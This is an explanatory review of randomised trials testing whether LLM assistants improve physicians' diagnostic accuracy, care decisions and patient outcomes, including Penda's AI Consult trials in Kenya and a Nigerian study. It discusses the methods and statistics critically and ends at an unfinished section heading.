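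The physicians made a diagnosis before and after consulting their assigned resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI tool Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional search. Without the comparison group, the 11-point gain with Prof. Valmed would have looked like an effect of the AI.

The physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy did. Those in the AI group were overconfident before they used the assistant and more so afterwards, with average confidence rising from 39% to 57%. The same pattern appeared in the group that used ordinary search.

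Saving almost two minutes per case would be useful in a busy clinic if accuracy is equal, but the trial was too small to establish that it is.

### Trials with larger gains

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better way of working with GPT-4 would produce the benefit that the 2024 trial had not found. They reused that trial's cases and scoring with 70 new physicians. They wrote standing instructions that made GPT-4 compare its own analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they wrote their own answer first. The score without AI was 75%, and GPT-4 alone scored 87%.

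The 75% comes from the answers that physicians in one group gave before they saw the AI's opinion. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any benefit of taking a second look at the case, which ALLIANCE suggests can be large when the doctor also has something to consult. The result from the group that saw the AI's opinion first does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that a structured conversation helps.

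The transcripts also show that a doctor can make the AI's advice less independent by giving her own diagnosis first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI did. GPT-4 had been instructed to ignore the physician's answer when forming its own. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore leave her diagnosis out of the first message.

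*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, which participants saw without having to query the model. The 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists in France. One group worked without AI. The other gave an answer, saw the suggestion and could then revise. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 57.5% of answers with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

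All participants in the AI group saw GPT-5's suggestion, so any benefit they missed came from not recognising or not accepting good advice. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one correct answer became wrong after a bad suggestion.

Before seeing the suggestion, the AI group was right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The AI group may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could change, or they may have been weaker at these cases. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

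The largest gain came from Pakistan, where Qazi, Ali and colleagues trained 60 physicians to use LLMs and then gave half of them access to one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports average scores of 71.4% with the LLM and 42.6% with conventional resources. The trial shows that an LLM helps trained doctors. It does not show that the training made the difference, because both groups had it, although the paper concludes that doctors need AI education. Testing the effect of training would require giving every doctor the LLM and training only half of them.

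The benefit also varied between countries. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* describes a trial of GPT-4o with 249 physicians. Access to the model raised performance on standard cases by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands, which narrowed the gap between Kenya and the Netherlands. Physicians who used the model more gained more, but they chose how much to use it, so the extra use may not have caused the extra gain.

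### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the score measures | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Points for diagnostic reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Points for treatment decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | Points for diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Points for diagnostic reasoning | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with AI |
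| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| ALLIANCE | Correct leading diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The results vary partly because the comparison groups had different resources. The doctors without AI in Bentegeac's trial had no other aids, while those in ALLIANCE and both of Goh's trials could look things up. Most doctors can do so at work, so comparing AI with no aids overstates what it would add.

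A weak model can limit how much assistance helps, as it did in ALLIANCE. But GPT-4 alone scored about the same in Everett's study and the 2024 trial, so the model does not explain why only Everett's team found a benefit. The structured conversation is the most likely reason for the difference, but Everett's physicians also had more experience with LLMs.

Training is a less convincing explanation, because the physicians in the 2025 trial had only basic instruction and still gained. Doctors' scores without AI may matter more. The large gain in Pakistan was from a low starting score, which left more room for improvement, and the largest gain in the multi-country trial was in Kenya. In rheumatology, part of the group behind ALLIANCE had earlier found a benefit for medical students (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students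 in rheumatology*).

The effects of the task and the scoring are hard to separate. A treatment plan has many parts, and an LLM is good at suggesting parts a doctor forgot, so scores that reward completeness tend to favour doctors who use one. ALLIANCE scored a single diagnosis as right or wrong, so a longer list could not help, except on the top-three measure, where the AI group looked somewhat better.

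No trial varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects remain uncertain, and pooling trials does not resolve them. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) combined five randomised trials and found a standardised difference of 0.182 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.362. A standardised difference is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.182 would put the average clinician with AI ahead of about 57% of those without it. When the reviewers left out the trial with the largest effect, the interval included zero.

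This result provides almost no evidence about LLMs, because none of the five trials tested one. Four tested software that reads chest X-rays, and the fifth tested an older program that lists possible diagnoses. The review's figures also need checking. It gives 58 physicians for the fifth trial, but *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, which appears to analyse the same trial, gives 22. The review also reports an average of 0.381 for the four X-ray trials, a result of 0.022 for the fifth, and an overall average of 0.182. To produce that overall average, the fifth trial would need more than half of the total weight, although it was by far the smallest.

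### Whether the AI would do better alone

In several of these trials the AI working alone beat the doctors who used it, which suggests that the doctors' input made the results worse. GPT-5 outscored kidney specialists who had read its suggestions. The gap may be growing, because newer models are stronger. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a study in which a newer model scored a median of 89% on treatment cases, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The two physician medians match those in the 2025 trial, so the study probably reused that trial's cases and physician scores. It shows how much the models have improved, but not how well physicians would do with the newer model.

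The evidence is mixed on whether the model alone does better than doctors who use it. It did no better in the 2025 trial or in ALLIANCE, and its small lead in Everett's trial could be due to chance. Scores on diagnostic reasoning can also mislead. Under the 19-point scheme used in the 2024 trial and Everett's, the final diagnosis and the next steps carried only 4 points. The other 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and writing out the evidence for and against them, which an LLM does quickly and thoroughly. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that it diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly.

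Even the AI working alone relied on a clinician, who had already talked to the patient, done the examination, ordered the first tests and decided which findings to mention. When Goh's team edited the 2024 cases, they replaced "livedo reticularis", a term that points strongly to certain diseases, with a plain description of a purple, red, lacy rash. That made the case harder, but someone still had to notice the rash and see that it was lacy. The physicians in the trial could have done this for a real patient, whereas GPT-4 received the description as text.

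Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant in consultations where doctors had to gather some of the history themselves. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM, which answered only the questions the doctors asked. In some consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors could not use any other aids, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors led every consultation, so the study does not show how well the assistant would take a history without them.

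Patients' wishes are harder to put into a written case. The 2025 paper describes a two-centimetre lung nodule found by chance. The right plan might be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, a scan if she is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, or repeated imaging if she has a limited life expectancy. An LLM can weigh these facts if the case includes them. In a clinic, someone has to discover them first, and a patient may not know what she wants until a doctor has explained the choices. The market trader with the painful knee, for example, will mention that she cannot be drowsy at her stall only if the conversation reaches that subject.

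The argument for AI is stronger when its job is only to check a plan once the facts are on paper. Wu's team had models review one another's plans. Review by a different company's model scored 2.6 points higher than self-review, though the result depended on a strong model making the final revision. A second model can therefore catch some of the mistakes a human reviewer might, but it has to work from the same written facts.

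## Whether assistance improves decisions about real patients

A written case comes with a fixed set of facts and an agreed answer, but with a real patient the clinician has to decide what to ask, examine and write down, and there is no agreed answer to check against. Decision quality in live care means how well the clinician's questions, tests, diagnosis and treatment suited the patient, given what a competent clinician could have found out at the time. It is separate from the patient's outcome, since a patient can do badly after a good decision or come to no harm after a poor one.

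The result of measuring it depends on who judges the decision and what that judge can see.

| Judge | Information used | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as "offer this patient a vaccine" | Orders and results in the record | Reasons the rule does not suit this patient |
| A physician who reads the note | What the clinician wrote | Anything the clinician overlooked or did not record |
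| A physician who examines the same patient | The physician's own history and examination | The physician's own mistakes and habits |
| A laboratory test | Blood or urine | Everything except the condition it tests for |

### What older decision support achieved

Most trials of conventional decision support tested systems that followed fixed rules. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). Prescribing improved by 4.4 points and test ordering by 6.8. In the median comparison group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so a typical system would raise that to about 45%.

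Results varied widely, and Kwan's team could not explain most of the variation. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. Gains were 4.8 points larger in trials where clinicians had to give a reason for rejecting the advice, and 4.4 points larger where they could carry out the advice from within the alert. Other differences between the trials may explain these larger gains.

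Thirty of the trials also reported clinical endpoints, such as reaching a blood pressure target. The median gain there was only 0.3 points.

In these trials, the system's own recommendation counted as the right answer. That is reasonable for a vaccination reminder, but an LLM assistant may comment on any part of a visit. No single rule covers all of that, so researchers testing such an assistant need someone to judge each visit.

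### The Penda study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of its 15 Nairobi clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 patient visits in total, but the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. Two swapped digits probably explain the difference, because OpenAI's announcement, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), lists 20,859 visits in the AI group where the paper lists 20,589.

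A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes alone. They did not know the study concerned an AI tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards. The approximate error rates below are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its figures for the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

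| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The absolute improvements range from about 4 to 9 percentage points, similar to the average for older decision support systems. AI Consult achieved these improvements across nearly all the conditions that Penda treats, whereas most older systems targeted a few. The confidence intervals for the relative reductions were 7% to 24% for diagnosis and 7% to 18% for treatment. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics barely changed either result.

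Reviewers often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.22. Random disagreement between blinded reviewers tends to hide a real difference between groups rather than create a false one. But it makes the error rates uncertain, since a more lenient panel might have found errors in far fewer than 57% of treatments.

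Access to the tool changed little at first. In the opening weeks, clinicians with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where the software ran but displayed nothing. Treatment errors in that first month were 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

Penda then encouraged clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic promoted it, and managers coached clinicians one to one. Each clinician in the AI group was also shown their own rate of unresolved red warnings and how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group.

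The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the campaign. Individual coaching and rankings can improve care without any AI, and the comparison group had no such rankings. Penda's engineers also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, so the larger effect afterwards does not show how much the campaign added.

Clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer warnings over time. The share of visits in which the first review came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and did not fall in the other group. Korom's team sees this as a sign of learning, which may include learning to write notes that don't set off warnings as well as learning about medicine.

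OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. AI Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. Random assignment and blinded reviewers limit how much that interest could affect the ratings, but no independent group carried out the analysis. Penda and PATH, a non-profit health organisation, were already running a randomised trial of the tool's effects on patients' health when the results appeared.

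### The Nigerian study

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge plans for patients they had examined themselves. The study ran in two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, from January to May 2025. The 21 health workers who took part had a three-year diploma in community health. Workers like them are sometimes the main provider in understaffed public clinics.

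Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who took a history and wrote a plan, including what to prescribe if a test came back positive. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a second version. The patients then gave their history again to a physician, who made an independent assessment and provided all the treatment, so no patient's care depended on the LLM.

Research staff then offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them. After the results came back, the physician rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order. A software fault had put the unassisted plan first in the early weeks, so the analysis of ratings uses only about 450 later patients.

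The health workers often acted on the advice, changing the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of consultations they said that the LLM had helped them provide better care. All 36 Penda clinicians who answered its survey said that AI Consult improved the quality of their care.

The on-site physicians saw little or no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was 0.9 points lower for the assisted ones. The confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from about 4 points better to 2 points worse, so a large benefit is unlikely. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell slightly, by 2.5 points from 38%. Missing and incorrect diagnoses did not change. Tests of no clinical use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

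These comparisons had no group that reviewed its plan again without the LLM, so any benefit of a second look would have counted in the LLM's favour. That makes it more striking that the improvement was so small. The physicians could sometimes tell which plan was assisted, but allowing for their guesses hardly changed the results.

Laboratory results provided an objective check. After the LLM's feedback, health workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests in total. It was the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and only one of the dropped tests would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised the health worker to confirm that the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker dropped the test and kept the malaria drug.

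Health workers also ordered 27 more anaemia tests, which found one more case, and 15 more urine tests, which also found one more. Testing 27 of the eligible adults at random would have found about three cases of anaemia, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance. Overall, the feedback did not significantly improve how well patients' planned treatment matched their test results.

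The tests also showed a limit of using the physicians as judges. Blood tests indicated anaemia in 49 patients, and for 45 of them neither the unassisted health workers nor the physicians had ordered the test. The physicians did, however, see the results before they rated the plans.

Incomplete histories explain part of the weak effect. When Abaluck's team reran the LLM with the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead of the health workers', its advice about tests moved closer to what the physicians had done. But it still made, on average, more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

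### Why the academic reviewers disagreed

Three academic physicians in Kano, with postgraduate training in family and community medicine, also reviewed plans for 59 of the patients. Abaluck's team chose patients for whom the on-site physician had rated the first plan very harmful or had seen a large change between versions. Two reviewers read each case, along with the on-site physician's note and the test results, without knowing which plan was assisted. The intervals below come from the paper's standard errors.

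| Judge of the same 59 patients | Unassisted plans with an error | Change with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 93% | 3.6 points lower (from 13 lower to 6 higher) |
| Academic reviewers | 63% | 15.8 points lower (from 24 to 7 lower) |

The intervals overlap, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain. A manual check suggested that the disagreement came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's feedback led health workers to address the raised readings, and the academic reviewers gave much more credit for this than the on-site physicians did.

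Either group could be right. The academic reviewers had more training and may have given proper weight to strokes that treatment would prevent years later. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came about a painful leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets. Local custom may matter too, since the LLM's standing instructions, written for these clinics, described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease.

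### How a better note can earn a better rating

A more general problem with chart review is that the reviewer sees only a description of the care. Suppose a man comes in with a cough. The clinician listens to his chest, finds it clear and tells him to return if he becomes breathless, but records only the cough and a prescription for syrup. A reviewer will reasonably mark the examination and the advice as missing. If an AI assistant reminds the clinician to record both, the rating improves even though the man received the same care.

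Better documentation alone can produce a large apparent benefit. Suppose reviewers find errors in 40 of 100 visits, but in 10 of those the clinician did the right thing and did not write it down. An assistant that leads clinicians to complete those 10 notes would cut measured errors by 25%, from 40 to 30, with no change in care.

A note can also be wrong even when it is complete and consistent. If a clinician misses a stiff neck in a patient with a headache, the note will describe an ordinary headache and a suitable treatment for it. The reviewer has no reason to object, whereas a physician who examined the patient might suspect meningitis.

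Better recording probably explains part of the result at Penda. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Errors fell most in the history, where it is easiest to mistake something the clinician didn't write down for something they didn't do. Korom's team also had LLMs rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The team acknowledges that notes revised in response to one LLM may score well with another.

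Better documentation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Reviewers also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group, and a prescription is part of the patient's treatment as well as the record. A reminder to document a temperature may also lead the clinician to take it.

Differences in the tools and in how they were tested may explain some of the contrast between the two studies. AI Consult interrupted clinicians only for serious problems, and the clinicians had weeks of coaching. In Kano, the LLM suggested 3.8 changes per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. The health workers also knew that no patient would receive the treatment they planned.

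A fall in errors measured by chart review therefore reflects both better care and better recording, in unknown proportions. Researchers can separate the two by having a second clinician examine a random sample of the patients, as in Kano, or by recording some consultations. They can also count things that do not depend on the wording of a note, such as the antibiotics the pharmacy dispensed.

### Accurate advice that doctors stopped opening

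A study in *Nature Medicine* tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs, in a busy hospital emergency department. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the researchers followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the system.

Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. One failure in 100 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but chance could explain that difference.

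Length of stay also depends on free beds and on queues for scans, so an unchanged figure does not rule out better decisions.

Doctors' uptake of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 17% six hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but a growing queue of patients could have the same effect. Doctors were more likely to open it for radiology consultations, so they may have saved it for cases where they expected it to help.

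The system's developers had earlier reported much larger benefits. In July, Technion UK (2026) reported their claim that SHAKED had cut the time to admit patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour, and waits for specialists by 25 minutes. Those figures may cover different months or parts of the visit from the study with a comparison unit, which is stronger evidence.

### Time and workload

AI Consult made visits longer. The median time a clinician spent on a visit was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, that difference would add up to more than an hour. The increase was largest in visits with many automatic reviews, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to comments.

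There is little evidence on whether decision support makes clinicians' work feel harder. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reviewed 21 studies, three of which concerned decision support. In two of these, both simulations, clinicians reported a lower workload with the software. In the third, which studied a sepsis alert in a children's emergency department, the average workload score rose from 43 to 57 out of 100. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

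AI scribes, which draft the note from the conversation and give no treatment advice, have better results. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* describes a randomised trial of two such products with 238 physicians. The workload review reports that physicians' task load fell with both products, and that one cut documentation time by 9.5%.

Record-search tools can also save time. Duke University's health system built Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised crossover trial in which Scout cut task completion time by 37.6% (confidence interval 31% to 44%). Accuracy was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

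Scout attracted many users at launch, but retention was weaker. Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, and 1,768 people tried it within 29 days. Among people who had started earlier, 59.8% used it again the following month and 45.9% were using it in the sixth month. The sixth-month figure comes mostly from early volunteers, so ordinary staff may behave differently. The most active fifth of users submitted 59% of the tasks. The median answer took about 40 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes. By comparison, Penda had to cut AI Consult's average response time to under three seconds to keep up with a consultation.

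Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the first three months. They estimate savings of $6 million in the first year from the chat window and several automated tasks. For the chat window, they multiplied the number of users by the minutes saved per user and a typical salary, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the figure for minutes saved. ChatEHR's summaries contained an estimated 2.3 unsupported statements each, and checking for them takes time.

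Users' impressions may not reliably show how much time a tool saves. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a summary tool for radiation oncology whose users reported saving a total of about 560 minutes a day. The reported savings varied widely among them and did not always mean less time spent reviewing charts. A registered randomised trial, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, is designed to compare 284 outpatient physicians with and without automatic summaries over 90 days. Its main measure is the physicians' own rating of their task load, and time data from the record system are only an exploratory outcome.

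## Whether patients do better

Many people who visit a primary care clinic have colds, rashes or stomach upsets that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, so better clinical decisions may not lead to better health. To find out whether an AI assistant helps patients, researchers have to follow them after the visit.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, the assistant in Penda's record system. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The patients saw 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, and 51 to use the same record system with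 the tool switched off. The trial excluded people who came for planned visits, such as vaccinations, or who needed emergency treatment on arrival.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency service, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. The composite outcome yields more events than deaths alone would, but it counts a return visit for a lingering cough the same as a death. It also includes some errors that may not have hurt anyone.

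The team could not reach 90 patients and excluded another 254 because more than one officer had treated them. Among the remaining 9,347, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Patients in the tool group did slightly worse in the raw count and better after adjustment, but chance could explain either difference.

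Public accounts of the trial gave different numbers. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the raw percentages. A reader who saw only one of them could be misled about which group had more failures.

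Unlike Penda's earlier study, this trial had no coaching campaign or rankings to encourage use, so it is a better test of the software alone. But it began in the same network four days after that study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably just been using AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink. A configuration error also temporarily gave some comparison officers access to the tool, which affected 45 visits.

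The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH sponsored it. Agweyu and colleagues report that two of the 15 authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. That makes the trial considerably more independent than the 2025 study.

### How adjustment can reverse a result

The odds ratio is 1.08 without adjustment and 0.77 with it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups had different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The trial randomised officers rather than clinics, and with only about six officers per clinic, some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group than in the other. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw an officer with it. At the Zimmerman clinic, 401 saw an officer without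 it and 1,088 with it, and at Kawangware, 24 without it and 329 with it.

If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, that group would have more failures overall even if the tool helped. Patients at those clinics might be sicker, for example, or live closer and return more readily. The figures below are invented.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
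| Clinic A | 10 failures in 1,000 patients (1.0%) | 2 in 250 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 10 failures in 250 patients (4.0%) | 32 in 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 20 failures in 1,250 patients (1.6%) | 34 in 1,250 (2.7%) |

In this example, the tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic. The combined totals make it look harmful because 80% of the AI group's patients went to clinic B, where failure was four times as common with or without the tool. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. The Kenyan analysis used a mixed-effects model, which allows each clinic and each officer a different baseline failure rate and estimates the tool's effect after accounting for those differences.

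The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. The odds ratio was similar, at 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03), when the model also included the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience. In absolute terms, the main estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (from 13 fewer to one more).

Still, the result changes direction after adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because there were only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, and the model behind the clinic estimates pulls each of them towards the overall average. The team also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group, and the estimate could shift if many of them had gone to a hospital elsewhere. Assigning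 half of the officers within each clinic to use the tool, as Penda did in its 2025 study, would have avoided much of the imbalance between the groups.

### Notes, prescriptions and costs

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times for completeness (1.24 to 2.27).

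These ratings come from chart review, where a better record can be mistaken for better care. The trial's software made this problem worse because it let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the text the panel rated highly may have been written by GPT-4o.

Prescribing did not detectably improve. Among the patients with a temperature of at least 38°C whose treatment the team examined, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The decision to give or withhold antibiotics was correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55). Six of 30 antimalarial prescriptions with the tool, and seven of 29 without it, went to patients who had a negative malaria test or no test. These groups were too small to rule out a moderate improvement or worsening.

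The tool did not lead officers to find more chronic disease either. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They classified 50% of adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes with the tool and 54% without it. Agweyu's team suggests that AI Consult had moved some patients from "at risk" to an established diagnosis. That explanation has little support, because the two groups had almost equal numbers of patients diagnosed with diabetes, 32 and 33. The team tested many secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one chance difference is unsurprising.

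After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool (4 to 25 cents), while running the LLM cost 4 cents per patient. The net saving of 11 cents comes to about $500 across the AI group, before spending on software development, support or training. The team had not planned this analysis in advance. Officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, or they may have prescribed slightly fewer across all patients, a change too small to detect among those with fever.

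The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas the 2025 study found a difference of more than three minutes. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, and 95% of those surveyed thought their consultation was the right length.

Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult drew her attention to his raised heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard an abnormal sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, the cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit would have counted as a success. Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which prevents strokes over years.

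### How many patients a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of patients per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of a significant result if the tool really changes the rate from p₁ to p₂.

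A trial would need about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, if patients were independent of one another. The variances for the two groups, 0.0196 and 0.0148, add up to 0.0344. Dividing that by the squared difference between the rates (0.005², or 0.000025) gives about 1,375, and multiplying by 7.84 gives the number of patients. Patients who share a clinician are not independent, so the Kenyan team planned to multiply the number by 1.5.

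| Fall to detect | Patients per group if independent | Patients per group × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.74% | 42,600 | 63,800 |
| Death or admission, 0.35% to 0.28% | 100,500 | 150,700 |

The trial's precision was limited mainly because its planners had expected the tool to halve treatment failures, from 2.0% to 1.0%, which was very optimistic. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower event rate than they had expected, but the rate in the comparison group was exactly the 2.0% they had assumed.

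A fall to 1.74% is closer to what Penda's earlier results would suggest. In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by 13% with AI Consult. If every treatment failure came from such an error, failures would also fall by 13%, from 2.0% to 1.74%. Many failures have other causes, so the true effect could easily be smaller, and the trial's adjusted estimate of a reduction of about 23% is probably too favourable to the tool. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients.

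A trial able to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would need more officers as well as more patients. The multiplier of 1.5, with about 90 patients per officer, implies that about 0.56% of the variation in outcomes is between officers. With 103 officers, the trial could therefore never provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients would (103 ÷ 0.0056), however many people each officer treated. Detecting that fall takes 21,600 independent patients across the two groups.

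Deaths and hospital admissions are more meaningful than treatment failures but much rarer. They occurred in 17 patients (0.4%) without the tool and 14 (0.3%) with it. Two outside academics commissioned by PATH estimated from simulations that the trial would need more than 100,000 patients to measure such events, and the team decided not to extend it. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a senior author, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000 when discussing treatment failures. That number fits deaths and admissions better, because a moderate fall in treatment failures could be detected with far fewer patients.

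### What the absence of serious harm rules out

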